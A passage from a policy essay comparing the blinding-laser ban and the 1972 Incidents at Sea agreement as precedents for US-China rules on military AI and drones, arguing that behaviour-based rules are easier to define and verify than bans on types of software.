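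Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* summarises an argument that the time is right for such an agreement, because armed forces are starting to use the technology but have not settled on its final form. Blinding lasers were at a similar stage in 1995. CNAS (2024) cautions that states cannot create norms just by declaring them, because norms depend on a shared understanding of proper behaviour. The 1972 agreement had an advantage because much of it restated good seamanship that captains on both sides already knew, whereas drone operators have no comparable tradition.

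Scenario exercises have also suggested that confidence-building measures may not work in a full-blown crisis, as War on the Rocks acknowledges. If so, these measures would be most useful for preventing accidents from starting a crisis.

### What carries over to AI

| Feature | Blinding lasers | Incidents at sea | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definable object | Yes, after long arguments | Yes: the movements of ships and aircraft | Yes for the movements of drones, but not for software |
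| Visible violations | Only partly | Usually | Only when the software controls something others can see |
| Shared interest | Stopping a cheap weapon from spreading | Avoiding accidental war | Avoiding accidents, but not giving up an advantage |
| Regular contact | Occasional conferences | Yearly reviews and naval attachés | Just beginning between the United States and China |

AI is general-purpose software, so a ban on a type of AI would be much harder to define than the laser ban. The same model might sort maintenance records and rank targets. Even for lasers, the negotiators disagreed about the word "specifically". The Americans thought it covered a weapon with several functions, while the French thought it meant a weapon designed only to blind. The delegates solved this by writing the American meaning into the text. A similar definition for AI would have to describe what people use a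 model for, and they can change that without altering the model.

Rules about behaviour avoid much of this difficulty. Sailors can see and film a drone that comes too close, whatever software it runs. The rule can also stay the same when the software changes. That would be a considerable advantage if, as a writer for Lawfare warns, measures to reduce AI risks must be flexible enough for ever more capable models. But such rules can't cover the software inside a command centre, because the other side can't see what it does.

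The Soviet navy's worry about its young captains may be the most encouraging precedent. A navy that doesn't fully trust its own drones also has a reason to want rules, because an accident could start a conflict it doesn't want. The American and Chinese navies may both be in this position. Their interest in rules could fade as drone software becomes more reliable, which is a reason to negotiate soon.

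The planned US-China incident channel could provide regular contact. But the officers who operate the drones would probably have to meet more than once a year, because engineers may update the software many times between annual reviews.

The naval agreement came after the collisions but before anything worse happened. Small accidents had shown both governments the danger and left them time to respond. Collisions between drones could provide a similar warning about AI, with less risk to life because nobody would be on board. But leaders who act on a false nuclear warning may not get a chance to correct the mistake, so rules for AI in warning systems would have to be made before any harm occurs, as the rule on blinding lasers was.
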